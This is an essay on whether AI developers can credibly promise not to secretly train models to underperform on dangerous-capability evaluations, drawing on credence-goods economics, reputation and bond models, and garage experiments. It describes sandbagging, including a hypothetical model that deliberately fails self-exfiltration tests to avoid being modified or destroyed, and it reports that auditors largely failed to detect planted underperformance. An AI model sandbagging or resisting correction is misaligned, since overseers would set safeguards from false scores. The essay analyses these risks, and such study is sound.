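# Can AI Developers Earn Trust That They Never Train Models to Underperform on Evaluations?

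## The promise and why outsiders cannot easily check it

An AI evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. The companies that build the most capable models, government institutes and a few independent nonprofits run evaluations before a release. Many evaluations measure skills that customers want, such as writing software. Others test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping a novice work towards a biological weapon. Developers and governments rely partly on the results of those tests to decide how much safeguarding a model needs.

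A developer can therefore gain from a low score, and it also controls the training that produces the score. Outsiders see the score but not the training. Anthropic's 2026 publication *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* starts from the premise that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs".

The promise is a developer's claim that it has not trained or altered a model to silently lower its evaluation results. A dishonest developer could make the same claim, so outsiders need other reasons to believe it. The claim might be believable if the developer has a valued reputation or money to lose, expects to face the same evaluators again, or has a third party with inside access vouch for it.

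### Evaluations and thresholds

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has funded work on AI testing, uses "evaluation" to mean the whole process of measuring a model's performance, including the test conditions, the tasks and the grading. That process can be elaborate for dangerous abilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes "threat simulation" tests in its technical report *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). In one such test, for biological weapons, novices attempt a simulated version of a core sequence of steps, some with the model's help and some without, and the assessors measure how much the model raises the success rate.

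A capability threshold is a level of ability that a developer or a government names in advance and ties to a consequence. Several developers have published safety frameworks built on this idea, and sixteen AI companies signed frontier safety commitments at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the frameworks specify in advance which capabilities are worrying, when the developer will test for them, and how the results will affect decisions about development or release. These are if-then commitments, meaning that if a model can do a certain thing, certain protections must be in place. Open Philanthropy notes that if-then commitments rely on accurate evaluations.

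For example, a policy might require expensive security once a model can complete half of a set of hacking tasks. A model that completes 60% would trigger the requirement. If the same model completes only 40% during the test, the requirement never applies, although the model is just as dangerous.

### Sandbagging by developers and by models

The usual word for this is sandbagging. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, who introduced much of the current vocabulary in 2024, define it as strategic underperformance on an evaluation. "Strategic" means that whoever causes the low score expects to benefit from it, which excludes accidents. For instance, if a new model's training data accidentally includes answers from weaker models, the new model may copy their mistakes and score badly even though nobody wanted it to.

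A model "underperforms" when it shows significantly less ability than it has. Its actual ability is hard to determine. Van der Weij and colleagues define it as the best result that anyone can get from the model with the best available methods, and they suggest approximating it by what a well-resourced party could get in a given period. An evaluator who tests the model poorly will also fall short of that result, so no one can tell from a low score alone whether the model is weak, the test is weak or the developer is dishonest.

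In their example of a dishonest developer, an imaginary company called WordMill finds in private tests that its new model, Mill-1, is much better than humans at changing people's political opinions. Stakeholders are pressing for a release, but the model must first pass the evaluations of the EU AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. WordMill knows which persuasion test the office uses and trains the model to do poorly on it. Mill-1 passes and goes on the market, and within weeks political parties are using it to win over voters on a large scale.

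In a companion example, the deception comes from the model, Mill-2, which has developed goals that its makers did not intend. It can copy itself off the company's servers, but it deliberately makes mistakes when evaluators test for that ability, because doing well might lead the company to modify or destroy it.

The promise concerns WordMill's conduct with Mill-1. A company knows, or can find out, what it set out to do in training. It can't know as well what a model is holding back for reasons of its own, so a developer could fully keep the promise and still release a model that sandbags. Evaluators have to worry about both the developer's training and the model's own sandbagging, but a company can sensibly make promises only about its training.

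The distinction between them is not sharp. Van der Weij and colleagues also imagine a model that WordMill has trained to care about profit. The model learns from its training documents that evaluations cost the company €100,000 and that models need to stay below certain thresholds, and it concludes that it should score low, though nobody at WordMill planned this. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, point to a more mundane possibility, that careless training, such as a shallow attempt to remove dangerous knowledge, could accidentally make a model underperform. The promise as worded covers only what a developer does on purpose, so it would not cover such cases. An evaluator might reasonably want a broader promise, in which the developer also says that it has looked for accidental underperformance.

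### Why a developer might want a low score

The most direct reason for a developer to make a model underperform is its own safety policy. Crossing a capability threshold can mean tighter security, a delayed release or restrictions on who may use the model, all of which are expensive and slow the developer down while competitors carry on. Legal duties that depend on measured ability can create the same incentive.

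On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models on a shared metric and use it to inform common safety standards. The metric, perplexity or "pretraining loss", measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training; lower is better. Pachocki also proposed common limits, which developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone. Such an agreement would give developers a further, strong reason to make their models underperform, because a bad score would let a company keep going while others had to stop.

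Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the proposal twelve days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) but saw three drawbacks in using loss as the basis for a limit. The one most relevant to the promise, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 recounts it in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), is that a developer can make its pretraining loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because neither customers nor the company's own staff care about that number for its own sake. A developer that wants to look weak on a broad index of the finished model's abilities must either ship a worse product or lie about the result, and an audit is more likely to catch that lie.

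Kaplan's other figures support the same conclusion. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, yet it scored 137 to o3's 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. A limit on loss alone would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan therefore wants to track ability after training is complete, test whether models can evade monitoring, and measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan also wants outside auditors inside the companies to verify the numbers. If such limits take effect, evaluation results will matter more than they do today, and developers will have more to gain from lowering their models' scores.

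Developers also have a strong incentive to make their models score well, because they advertise high scores to attract customers. A model that looked mediocre across the board would lose customers to rivals, so underperformance would benefit a developer only if it were selective. The model could underperform on skills that few customers want, or it could do badly on tests and well in use.

How reassuring this is depends on the ability. Few customers presumably choose a model for its knowledge of dangerous pathogens, so a low score there would cost the developer little in sales. Hacking is harder to separate from what customers want, because exploiting a software flaw takes some of the same skills as finding and repairing one, which software companies pay for. If a model excelled at programming but did strangely badly at hacking, an evaluator should be curious. That pattern would not prove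 deliberate underperformance, though, since a developer that had honestly removed hacking material from the training data might get the same result.

### Changes that do not break the promise

Developers routinely reduce dangerous abilities, or the display of them, for good reasons. They train models to refuse harmful requests. A model that refuses may score close to zero on a test of weapons knowledge it has, but testers can see the refusals and ask for a version without them. Developers also filter material on topics such as cyberattacks out of the training data, so that the model never learns some of it. They may also reduce a dangerous ability and say so, which is open capability removal.

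A recent case shows how much depends on the saying so. In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, meaning one whose files anyone can download and run. As Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports, Moonshot said that it had removed cyberattack-related material from training so that the release would not push the limits of what freely available models can do. It also gave figures from its in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

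| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| A version of K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cut was modest, giving up 9.5 points of a gain of about 57, and the model was still far better at hacking than the one before it. But Moonshot disclosed the cut, the reason for it, and the size of its effect. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) calls this account frank and unusual for a model launch.

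If Moonshot had made the same change and published only the 81%, that number would still have been true of the released model. By van der Weij and colleagues' definition, this would not have been sandbagging, because the model would have shown the ability it had. But people would have taken 81% for what Moonshot's methods produce, when the company already had a version that solved 90.5%. A government trying to judge how fast the company was advancing, or whether it had reached a shared limit, would have used the wrong figure. The promise therefore has to cover all silent reductions, not only sandbagging in the strict sense.

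The case would have been worse if the reduction had appeared only on the test. Then the 81% figure would have been false even for the released model, and Moonshot would have been in the same position as WordMill. A company could also announce a removal so superficial that a little further training would restore the ability. The announcement could be accurate and still lead readers to underestimate the danger, particularly for an open-weight model, which its maker cannot recall.

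Outsiders cannot fully check Moonshot's claim either, despite the company's openness. Maier observed at the launch that nobody outside the company could check the numbers until it published the weights, which it had promised to do by November 4. Once they have the weights, outsiders can test the released model, but not the 90.5% version, because Moonshot released only the trimmed one. So outsiders must take the company's word for the size of the cut, which is the most informative part of the disclosure. Moonshot had some reason not to invent the higher figure, since claiming it invites questions about a more dangerous model, but claiming it also advertises what the company can build.

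### Evaluation results as credence goods

Economists have studied this sort of problem for half a century, classifying goods by when the buyer learns their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) gives petrol as an example of an ordinary good, whose characteristics everyone knows. Clothes are search goods, which the buyer can judge by inspecting them before paying. Wine is an experience good, which the buyer can judge only by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. Car repair is the standard example, because the owner can see that the car runs again but often cannot tell whether it needed all the work on the bill.

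An AI model is for most purposes an experience good, meaning that buyers learn its quality by using it. A firm that buys access to a coding model learns within days whether the code works. A low score on a test for dangerous abilities is a different product, and its buyers are those who rely on it in deciding how to treat the model. They could be a regulator, a government institute, a rival developer that has agreed to slow down if others do, or the public. They seldom give the developer money in return for a low score. Instead, they ask less of the developer by requiring fewer safeguards, accepting an earlier release or allowing it to continue.

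Buyers learn little from using a model about whether its evaluation score was honest. If a model with a low hacking score goes on sale and no disaster follows, that is equally consistent with an honest score and with a dangerous model that nobody is yet known to have misused. Even a disaster would not settle the question, because the developer could say that the test was poor or that the attackers had found a new way to get more out of the model. Van der Weij and colleagues concede that it may be hard to show conclusively what a developer believed at the time.

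The buyer cannot solve the problem by running its own test either. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, ran its own test of the earlier Kimi K3 and found it better at hacking than GLM-5.2, which was the best open-weight model at hacking as of June 2026. Such a result does not depend on the developer's arithmetic or its choice of which scores to publish. But if the developer trained the model it supplied to do badly, a government laboratory may get the same misleading score as everyone else.

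Evaluators would not need the promise if they could detect such a model by examining it, but testers looking for planted underperformance did poorly in an exercise that the UK AI Security Institute ran with FAR.AI and Anthropic. Taylor and colleagues report that the testers classified only one of five models correctly, and two of five once they had more access. The sample is too small to estimate a detection rate, but the testers both missed a model that was underperforming and flagged models that were not. So for now, a developer that has kept its promise cannot count on proving it just by handing over the model.

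## When keeping an uncheckable promise pays

A developer may keep a promise that outsiders can't check if it would probably lose more than it gained by breaking the promise. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly with shops, car mechanics and police officers in mind. A small model captures much of what they found.

### The honesty condition

Suppose outsiders' trust is worth r to a developer each period (say, a year) because it brings lighter testing, quicker releases or government contracts. The developer can gain a further g per period if it cheats by secretly training its model to score low on evaluations. If it cheats, outsiders find out with probability p each period, and once they do, they never trust it again. The developer discounts the future, valuing money that arrives one period later at a fraction δ of its value today.

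An honest developer collects r in every period, so its reputation has a present value of

V = r + δr + δ²r + … = r/(1 − δ)

A developer that cheats once gains g now and, with probability p, loses V from the next period on. The expected loss, seen from today, is δpV. So honesty pays if

g ≤ δpV = δp·r/(1 − δ)

The same condition applies to a developer that plans to cheat in every period until someone notices. Its expected total is (r + g)/(1 − δ + δp), which exceeds V exactly when g exceeds the limit above.

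Now let the developer also post a bond B, a deposit that keeps earning interest for the developer but that it forfeits if outsiders catch it. Cheating then puts both V and B at risk, and the condition becomes

g ≤ δp(V + B)

With r = 10 and δ = 0.9, the reputation is worth V = 100, and the limits are as follows:

| Detection probability p | Bond B | Largest gain that honesty survives |
|---|---|---|
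| 0.05 | none | 4.5 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 9 |
| 0.65 | none | 58.5 |
| 0 | any size | 0 |

If the probability of detection is 0.05, a developer with a reputation worth 100 will cheat for any gain above 5. Adding a bond of 100 raises that threshold only to 10. Raising the probability of detection to 0.65 without a bond raises it to 65. At the original probability, that would take a bond of 1,200. If there is no chance of detection, the size of the bond doesn't matter, because nobody will collect it.

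The probability p is the chance that a broken promise is discovered and that the discovery is believed, so a suspicious score that the developer can explain away doesn't count as detection. When outsiders have only the model to examine, p may well be low, since testers did so badly in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise.

Two features of the model make reputation look more effective than it is. First, the model assumes that outsiders who lose trust in the developer never regain it. If they started trusting it again after five periods, the limit in the first row would fall from 4.5 to about 1.8. Second, r is easy to overestimate because it includes only the income the developer would lose if people stopped believing its evaluation results. A company whose customers care mainly about how well its model writes code could have enormous sales but a small r.

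### Why trust has to be profitable

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what would make a firm deliver the quality it had promised if no court enforced contracts. They assumed that managers care only about wealth. They also assumed that customers tell each other everything, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all of them in the next period, which means that p is 1 in the terms used above.

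Even then, firms cheat under textbook competition, because competition pushes the price down to cost. Future sales then bring no profit, so r is zero and the firm loses nothing by cheating. A firm will stay honest only if the price is far enough above cost that the discounted profits from future sales exceed the one-time gain from cheating. (More exactly, the price must exceed the costs that the firm could recover by leaving the business.) Klein and Leffler trace the idea to Adam Smith, who noted that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workmen because people trusted them with precious metals.

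A higher price also makes cheating more profitable, because the cheater sells its inferior product at that price. Klein and Leffler show that a high enough premium still deters cheating unless the firm can expand its output enough when it cheats. At an interest rate of 5%, the increase would have to be more than twenty times the firm's honest output. AI developers are probably in a similar position. Commercial success may make being trusted more valuable, but it also raises the cost of delaying a release, so a developer's size alone is weak evidence of whether it will keep the promise.

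How large the premium must be is the subject of Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, a working paper whose published version is *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983). A seller with a good name can "milk" it by cutting quality to the legal minimum, charging the old price for one more period and leaving the market. To prevent this, the premium must at least equal the interest rate times the money saved by cutting quality. If buyers notice a cut only some of the time, the required premium is larger:

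premium = interest rate × saving ÷ probability of detection

This is the honesty condition rearranged, with the premium replacing r and the saving replacing g. A δ of 0.9 corresponds to an interest rate of about 11%. A developer would need trust worth about 44 per period to resist a gain of 20 if p were 0.05, but only about 3.4 if p were 0.65. Shapiro gives a product's safety features as an example of an attribute that buyers may fail to detect even after purchase.

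Slow detection has a similar effect to a higher interest rate. If outsiders needed three periods instead of one to discover a single act of cheating, honesty would remain the better choice only for gains from cheating of up to about 3.6, down from 4.5.

Shapiro also finds that a minimum quality standard reduces the premium buyers pay, because a seller can't cut quality as far. The equivalent for AI would be safeguards that every advanced model must have, whatever its score. A developer that cheated on a hacking test would then save only the difference between the basic safeguards and the full set. This lowers g without anyone having to detect the cheating.

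Reputation can work even if buyers judge quality poorly. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, modelled customers who judge quality imperfectly even after using a product, and found that better firms still end up with more customers because fewer leave dissatisfied. But this works only if bad firms disappoint people more often than good ones do, and a falsely low evaluation score may disappoint nobody for years.

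### Putting money at stake

The idea of a bond comes from work on corruption. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) considered how a government could keep its enforcers from taking bribes. It can pay them more than they would earn elsewhere, so that they lose money if they are dismissed. This deters bribery if the loss from dismissal, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, exceeds the bribe. The government can recoup the extra wages by charging officers a fee when they join. The fee acts as a bond, which officers earn back by staying honest.

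*Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) applied the same reasoning to ordinary jobs. In its simplest model, a worker gains 1 by shirking and forfeits a bond if the employer notices, which happens with probability p. To deter shirking, the bond must be at least 1/p, which is 20 if p is 0.05 and 100 if p is 0.01. The employer should therefore spend nothing on monitoring beyond what happens in the normal course of business, and ask for a large enough bond instead.

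Actual employers do nearly the opposite. Dickens and colleagues counted about 7% of American private-sector workers outside farming as supervisors or inspectors in 1983, while explicit up-front bonds were rare. They found legal restrictions on penalty clauses and the damage that harsh punishments do to morale more plausible explanations than workers' lack of cash or fear of losing the bond through an honest mistake. If workers lacked the cash, firms would at least take what they had, and Dickens and colleagues doubted that fear of honest mistakes accounts for much of the monitoring.

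They also discuss a difficulty that seems more relevant to AI developers, though they doubt it constrains the typical employer. Whoever holds the bond has a reason to make a false accusation and keep the money. Sending forfeited bonds to charity doesn't fully solve this, because an employer could still threaten to declare a worker's bond forfeited unless the worker accepted lower pay. A government holding a developer's bond could likewise threaten to declare a breach to win an unrelated concession. A neutral certifier could decide whether a breach occurred, but then everyone would depend on the certifier's honesty and on how much it can see.

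The required bond also grows quickly as detection becomes less likely. To resist a gain of 20, the developer in the example would need a bond of about 344 if p were 0.05, and about 2,120 if p were 0.01. Bonds therefore look most useful as a supplement to reasonably good detection. They can make up for a weak reputation, but a developer might refuse to post the sums needed to make up for very weak detection.

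### False accusations

So far an honest developer has had nothing to fear. Suppose instead that in each period outsiders wrongly conclude, with probability q, that an honest developer has cheated, and that this ends their trust for good. An honest reputation is then worth less, because the developer may lose it anyway:

V = r/(1 − δ + δq)

Cheating also adds less to the risk, since it raises the chance of losing trust only from q to p. Without a bond, honesty pays if

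g ≤ rδ(p − q)/(1 − δ + δq)

With p = 0.05 and q = 0.02, the reputation is worth about 85 instead of 100, and the limit falls from 4.5 to about 2.3. Most of the fall comes from the narrower gap between p and q.

This makes greater suspicion risky. If evaluators treated more odd results as proof of sandbagging, they might raise the chance of catching a cheat (p) from 0.05 to 0.10 but also raise the chance of accusing an honest developer (q) from 0.02 to 0.07. They would catch twice as many cheats, but the largest gain from cheating at which honesty is still the better choice would drop to about 1.7. If p and q were equal, a developer would lose nothing by cheating. Better evidence that raised p to 0.65 and left q at 0.02 would instead raise the limit on gains to about 48.

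False accusations are a real danger, since the UK exercise produced false alarms too. An honest developer that posted a bond of 100 while facing a q of 0.02 should expect to lose about 15 of it, in present value, to a false accusation. A developer might refuse to post a bond for that reason alone, and outsiders should take this into account when they interpret a refusal.

### Races that may end soon

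The discount factor δ reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be a next period in which trust still matters. An AI developer might expect the current race to end because one company pulls decisively ahead, governments take control of development, or the technology changes the world so much that today's reputations lose their value.

Suppose the developer sees a 30% chance of this in each period. Then δ falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, the value of its reputation falls from 100 to about 27, and with p = 0.05 the limit falls from 4.5 to about 0.85. With a 50% chance, the limit is about 0.4. The limit falls because the developer expects its reputation to matter for fewer periods, even though it is just as patient and outsiders are just as good at detection.

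A bond keeps more of its effect, because its value doesn't depend on years of future trust. With the 30% chance that the race ends, a bond of 100 raises the limit from 0.85 to about 4.0, even if the developer gets the bond back as soon as the race is over. If the bond were held for one more period, so that the developer could still lose it over a late discovery, the limit would be about 5.4.

The gain from cheating may also be larger near the end. If a lead of a few months could decide the race, avoiding a delay would be worth far more than in an ordinary year. The temptation to cheat is therefore likely to peak when reputation is least able to deter it.

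A known final date is even worse, because in the last period the developer has no future trust to lose. It therefore cheats, and outsiders who foresee this stop trusting it beforehand. The developer then has no reason to keep its promise in the period before, and the same argument applies to every earlier period. Game theorists resolved this problem in the 1980s by assuming that outsiders are unsure what sort of player they face. If a few players would always keep their word, an opportunist can benefit for a while by imitating them.

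### How a good record can wear out

Such imitation doesn't last forever if outsiders observe behaviour imperfectly. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) studied a long-lived player facing a series of short-lived ones, who see only noisy signals of its actions. The long-lived player may be a committed type, which always behaves the same way, or a normal type, which acts in its own interest. They proved that the normal type can't permanently keep a reputation for behaviour it would have no reason to follow if everybody knew its type.

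A good record weakens a developer's incentive to keep its promise. Suppose a suspicious result is three times as likely from a cheat as from an honest developer. Outsiders who were 50% sure of a developer's honesty will be 25% sure after seeing the result, while those who were 99% sure will still be 97% sure. A developer with a good record can therefore cheat a little, and then a little more, because no single result reduces trust in it much. Over time the results add up, and outsiders learn whether the developer is honest.

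The result does not hold when observation is perfect. Cripps and colleagues explain that any deviation then reveals the player's type at once and can trigger punishment, so a reputation can last. Their theorem also assumes that every signal can arise whatever the player does. A leaked internal instruction to lower a score would violate that assumption, because an honest developer would never have written one.

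The strength of the evidence therefore affects which developers have the most reason to keep the promise. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, describes a model by Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn in which any bad news is conclusive. In that model, firms with the best reputations work hardest to avoid bad news because they have the most to lose, while firms with poor reputations may stop trying. A developer with a long clean record has a reason to be careful if staff might come forward with documents, but could become careless if evaluators have only odd scores to go on.

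Cripps and colleagues suggest that a reputation lasts only if doubt about the player is continually renewed, for instance because the player's type can change. Companies change in this way when they get new leaders, new owners or new financial pressures. An evaluator that reassesses a developer after each such change, whatever its past record, would preserve more of the developer's incentive to keep its promise.

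### The mechanic who avoids the right repair

All of this assumes that concern for reputation pushes a developer towards good behaviour, but it can also do the reverse. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) presents a model in which an honest expert's wish to look honest destroys the entire value of the expert's services.

The expert is a car mechanic. Each car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. An honest mechanic wants to do the right repair. A bad mechanic always replaces the engine. Motorists can see which repairs earlier customers got, but not which repairs their cars needed.

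Suppose the right repair is worth 10 to both the mechanic and the motorist, and the wrong one is worth −15 to both. An honest mechanic has had a run of cars that really did need new engines, and one more engine replacement will convince motorists to stay away for good. The next car needs an engine too. If he replaces it, he gets 10 today and nothing afterwards. If he does a useless tune-up, he loses 15 today but proves his honesty, since a bad mechanic never does tune-ups. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9 and steady business from then on, the future is worth 90, so he does the tune-up for a total of 75.

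Motorists know that at this point even an honest mechanic will give them a tune-up whatever is wrong with the car, so they don't come. That makes the previous engine replacement the decisive one, and the same reasoning applies to it, and so on back to the first customer. Wolitzky shows that if motorists always hire a mechanic whom they know to be honest, they never hire a sufficiently patient mechanic whose honesty is in any doubt, however small the chance that he is bad. Patience supports honesty in the simple model, but here it keeps customers away.

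An AI developer could face a similar choice. Removing dangerous knowledge from a model is useful safety work, but from outside it can look like sandbagging. If evaluators treat surprisingly low scores as a bad sign, an honest developer might leave the knowledge in and rely on refusals and monitoring instead. Using the earlier numbers, if removal raised the developer's risk of a false accusation from zero to 0.02 per period, the value of its reputation would fall from 100 to about 85. The developer would then skip any removal it valued at less than about 15.

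It is more doubtful that the whole relationship would collapse, as the mechanic's business does. *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) identifies the main conditions for the effect. Customers must be free to stay away, and every action that would attract them must have some chance of looking like the work of a bad type. Better information about results removes the problem only if it is perfectly accurate. The effect also disappears if customers think it likely enough that the expert is unconditionally honest.

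The condition about appearances fits AI developers fairly well, at least for safety training that lowers scores. The condition that the other party is free to stay away fits less well. A motorist who drives past learns nothing more about the mechanic, but a government that distrusts a developer can keep testing its models and demand more access. A rival developer is more like the motorist, since it could abandon an agreement to slow down and stop caring about the other side's scores.

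Evaluators also return to the same developer, unlike the motorists in Ely and Välimäki's model. Ely and Välimäki found that the parties can avoid the loss when all of them have long-run objectives, so a government institute that expects to test a developer's next ten models could tolerate a few suspicious results to learn more. But *Bad reputation due to incompetent expert* (2025) describes a related model in which the adviser may lack expertise, and an uninformed adviser's concern for reputation can shut down the market even when the customer is long-lived.

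The largest difference is that a developer can explain itself and back up the explanation. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) begins with the common advice to ask a mechanic for the replaced part. The AI equivalent is a copy of the model from before the removal, which an evaluator could test privately against the released version. Moonshot had such a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

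A developer that filters dangerous material out of the data before training begins has no unfiltered model for comparison, unless it pays to train one. With this kind of safety work, the developer is still tempted to fake the result by training the model to underperform. Evaluators could reduce that temptation by examining the filtering records before they draw conclusions from a low score.

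## Car repair and laboratory markets for expert services

Economists have tested these theories in real garages and in laboratory experiments where students play sellers and customers. The researchers know what each customer needed, usually because they created the problem, so they can count how often experts cheat and compare remedies.

### Three ways to cheat

An expert can cheat a customer in three ways. Overtreatment means doing more than the customer needs, such as replacing an engine that needed only a tune-up. Undertreatment means doing too little to solve the problem. Overcharging means billing for work that the expert didn't do, such as replacing a filter.

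Sandbagging most resembles undertreatment. A model's abilities determine which safeguards it needs, so a developer that lowers the model's score makes cheaper safeguards look sufficient. But a driver usually notices undertreatment because the car still doesn't work, whereas a government that relied on a false score may notice nothing for years. In this respect sandbagging is more like overcharging, which leaves the customer with a working car and no sign of fraud.

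### An experiment with 936 students

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter published the first large experiment on such markets in 2011. In it, 936 students played in groups of four sellers and four customers for 16 rounds. In each round a customer had either a minor or a major problem, with equal probability, and only a seller who took the customer on knew which. The cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and solved only minor problems, while the expensive one cost 6 and solved both kinds. A solved problem was worth 10 points to the customer and an unsolved one nothing. Sellers set their own prices, and anyone who didn't trade received 1.6 points. Four points were worth one euro.

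The researchers switched four features on or off, which gave 16 versions of the game:

- Liability: the seller had to solve the problem, so undertreatment was impossible.
- Verifiability: the seller had to charge for the treatment actually given, so overcharging was impossible.
- Reputation: customers could recognise sellers and recall how each had treated them, but not how the seller had treated others.
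- Competition: customers could choose among the four sellers instead of facing one at random.

The most telling versions came out as follows. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the players achieved.

| Features switched on | Customers who traded | Undertreatment | Overcharging | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 88% | 18% |
| Liability | 82% | impossible | 75% | 84% |
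| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | impossible | 16% |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 62% | 27% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 79% | 13% |
| Reputation and competition | 85% | 64% | 62% | 14% |
| Verifiability, reputation and competition | 93% | 36% | impossible | 46% |

Liability was the only single feature with a statistically significant effect on efficiency. Customers paid more with liability, about 7.8 points per treatment instead of 7.1, but still ended up better off. Competition lowered prices and brought in more customers but did not make sellers treat them any better.

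Verifiability failed even though theory predicted that it would work as well as liability. In theory, sellers would set prices that earned them the same profit on both treatments, leaving them no reason to choose the wrong one. They set such prices only about 4% of the time. The most common prices were 6 for the cheap treatment, a profit of 4, and 8 for the expensive one, a profit of 2, so sellers earned more by undertreating.

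This led Dulleck and Kerschbamer to withdraw their earlier advice to ask the mechanic for the replaced parts. A replaced part shows that the mechanic did the work, but not that the car needed it or that it was enough. Similarly, an AI inspection could confirm that a developer had applied every safeguard required by its model's score. If the score was falsely low, the developer would pass with too few safeguards. An evaluator learns more by testing a copy of the model from before a capability removal, because that test provides evidence about whether the score was right.

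Reputation did better when combined with verifiability and competition. With all three, undertreatment was 36%, against 60% with verifiability alone, and efficiency was 46% instead of 16%. Reputation seems to account for most of the fall in undertreatment, since the rate was 38% with verifiability and reputation but no competition, though that smaller comparison was not statistically significant. The three features together still achieved little more than half the efficiency of liability alone.

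### Why liability did more than reputation

Part of the reason is that the experiment imposed liability by making it impossible for sellers to undertreat, so no customer had to detect cheating, prove it or go to court. In terms of the honesty condition, liability reduced the gain from undertreatment to zero, while reputation only put some future income at risk.

Real liability laws depend on detection and proof. In *Credence goods in the literature*, a review of the research since 2006, Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) point out that a car may run well when the owner collects it and show the same fault a few weeks later. A longer period of liability would catch more bad repairs, but it would also cover breakdowns that the mechanic didn't cause, and owners might take less care of their cars. A court would have similar trouble establishing why an AI model that had scored low on an evaluation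 later helped someone carry out an attack. The 84% is therefore best read as what liability could achieve if enforcement were perfect.

Reputation had little chance to work. Customers knew only their own experience, and in the versions without competition they could punish a seller only by refusing to trade. Everyone also knew the game would end after 16 rounds, which is why Dulleck and Kerschbamer had predicted that reputation alone would change nothing.

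Letting sellers build a reputation raised the share of customers who traded from 45% to 63%, but sellers undertreated them about as often as before. Customers in this version earned an average of 0.75 points per round, less than the 1.6 they would have earned by not trading. Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggest that the chance to build a reputation may make customers too trusting. Evaluators could make the same mistake if they tested a developer's models less thoroughly because the company appeared to have a lot to lose.

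Overcharging fell from 88% to 62%, even though customers couldn't tell when they were overcharged. This may be because they could see the price. Half of them had only a minor problem, so a seller who always charged the high price looked suspicious, and occasionally charging the low price could make the seller seem honest.

Even with none of the four features in place, about a quarter of the sellers gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds. A similar number always gave the cheap treatment and charged for the expensive one. So a developer might keep the promise without any incentive, simply because its leaders are honest. But the sellers were students playing for a few euros, and their customers couldn't tell in advance which sellers were honest.

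### Garages and planted faults

Schneider (2012), in *Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services*, tested whether the prospect of repeat business makes real mechanics more honest. He loosened the battery cable of a used Subaru, drained some of its coolant and drove the car to garages. He told them it sometimes didn't start and asked for a thorough inspection. According to *Should you trust your auto repair garage?* (2012), 27 of 40 garages told him about the cable and only 11 about the coolant, although low coolant can ruin an engine. Ten recommended expensive repairs that the car clearly didn't need, such as a new battery or starter motor. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that more than half of the repairs in the study were unnecessary.

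On some visits Schneider gave a home address near the garage and said he was looking for a regular mechanic, while on others he said he was about to move away. The prospect of repeat business lowered the diagnosis fee by about 37%, but made no significant difference to how many faults the garages missed or how many needless repairs they proposed. According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, Schneider's explanation is that garages try to attract repeat customers with things that customers can easily observe. An AI developer that wanted to please evaluators might similarly publish longer safety reports and answer questions faster, without changing how it trains its models.

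The study was small enough to miss a moderate effect. Mechanics probably also overlooked some faults through carelessness, and a mechanic who never noticed the low coolant couldn't have mentioned it for the sake of reputation.

Evidence from Germany points the other way. *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?* (Rasch and Waibel, 2015) uses data from tests in which the ADAC, the German automobile club, planted the same five faults in members' cars and sent the cars to garages for inspection. Rasch and Waibel counted a garage as overcharging if it billed for more repairs than it had carried out. They treated a location within 1,500 metres of a motorway as a sign of weak concern for reputation, because the ADAC tows broken-down cars to the nearest garage and those customers seldom return. Garages near a motorway were 7.7 percentage points more likely to overcharge. Garages whose debts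 exceeded their assets were 11.4 points more likely to overcharge, and garages with many competitors nearby were 7.8 points less likely.

Those estimates depend on very few cases. Of the 134 garages, 6 overcharged, and 3 of those were near a motorway. If overcharging garages had been near a motorway as often as honest ones, one or two of the 6 would have been. The simple difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. The reputation effect was also no longer significant when Rasch and Waibel added 25 garages from a single chain, which required them to leave out the financial variable.

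The conflict with Schneider may therefore be partly due to chance in a small sample. The two studies also looked mainly at different kinds of fraud. Schneider found no effect of repeat business on missed or unnecessary repairs. His data contained only three cases of overcharging in 51 visits, as Rasch and Waibel note, too few to show whether repeat business reduced it.

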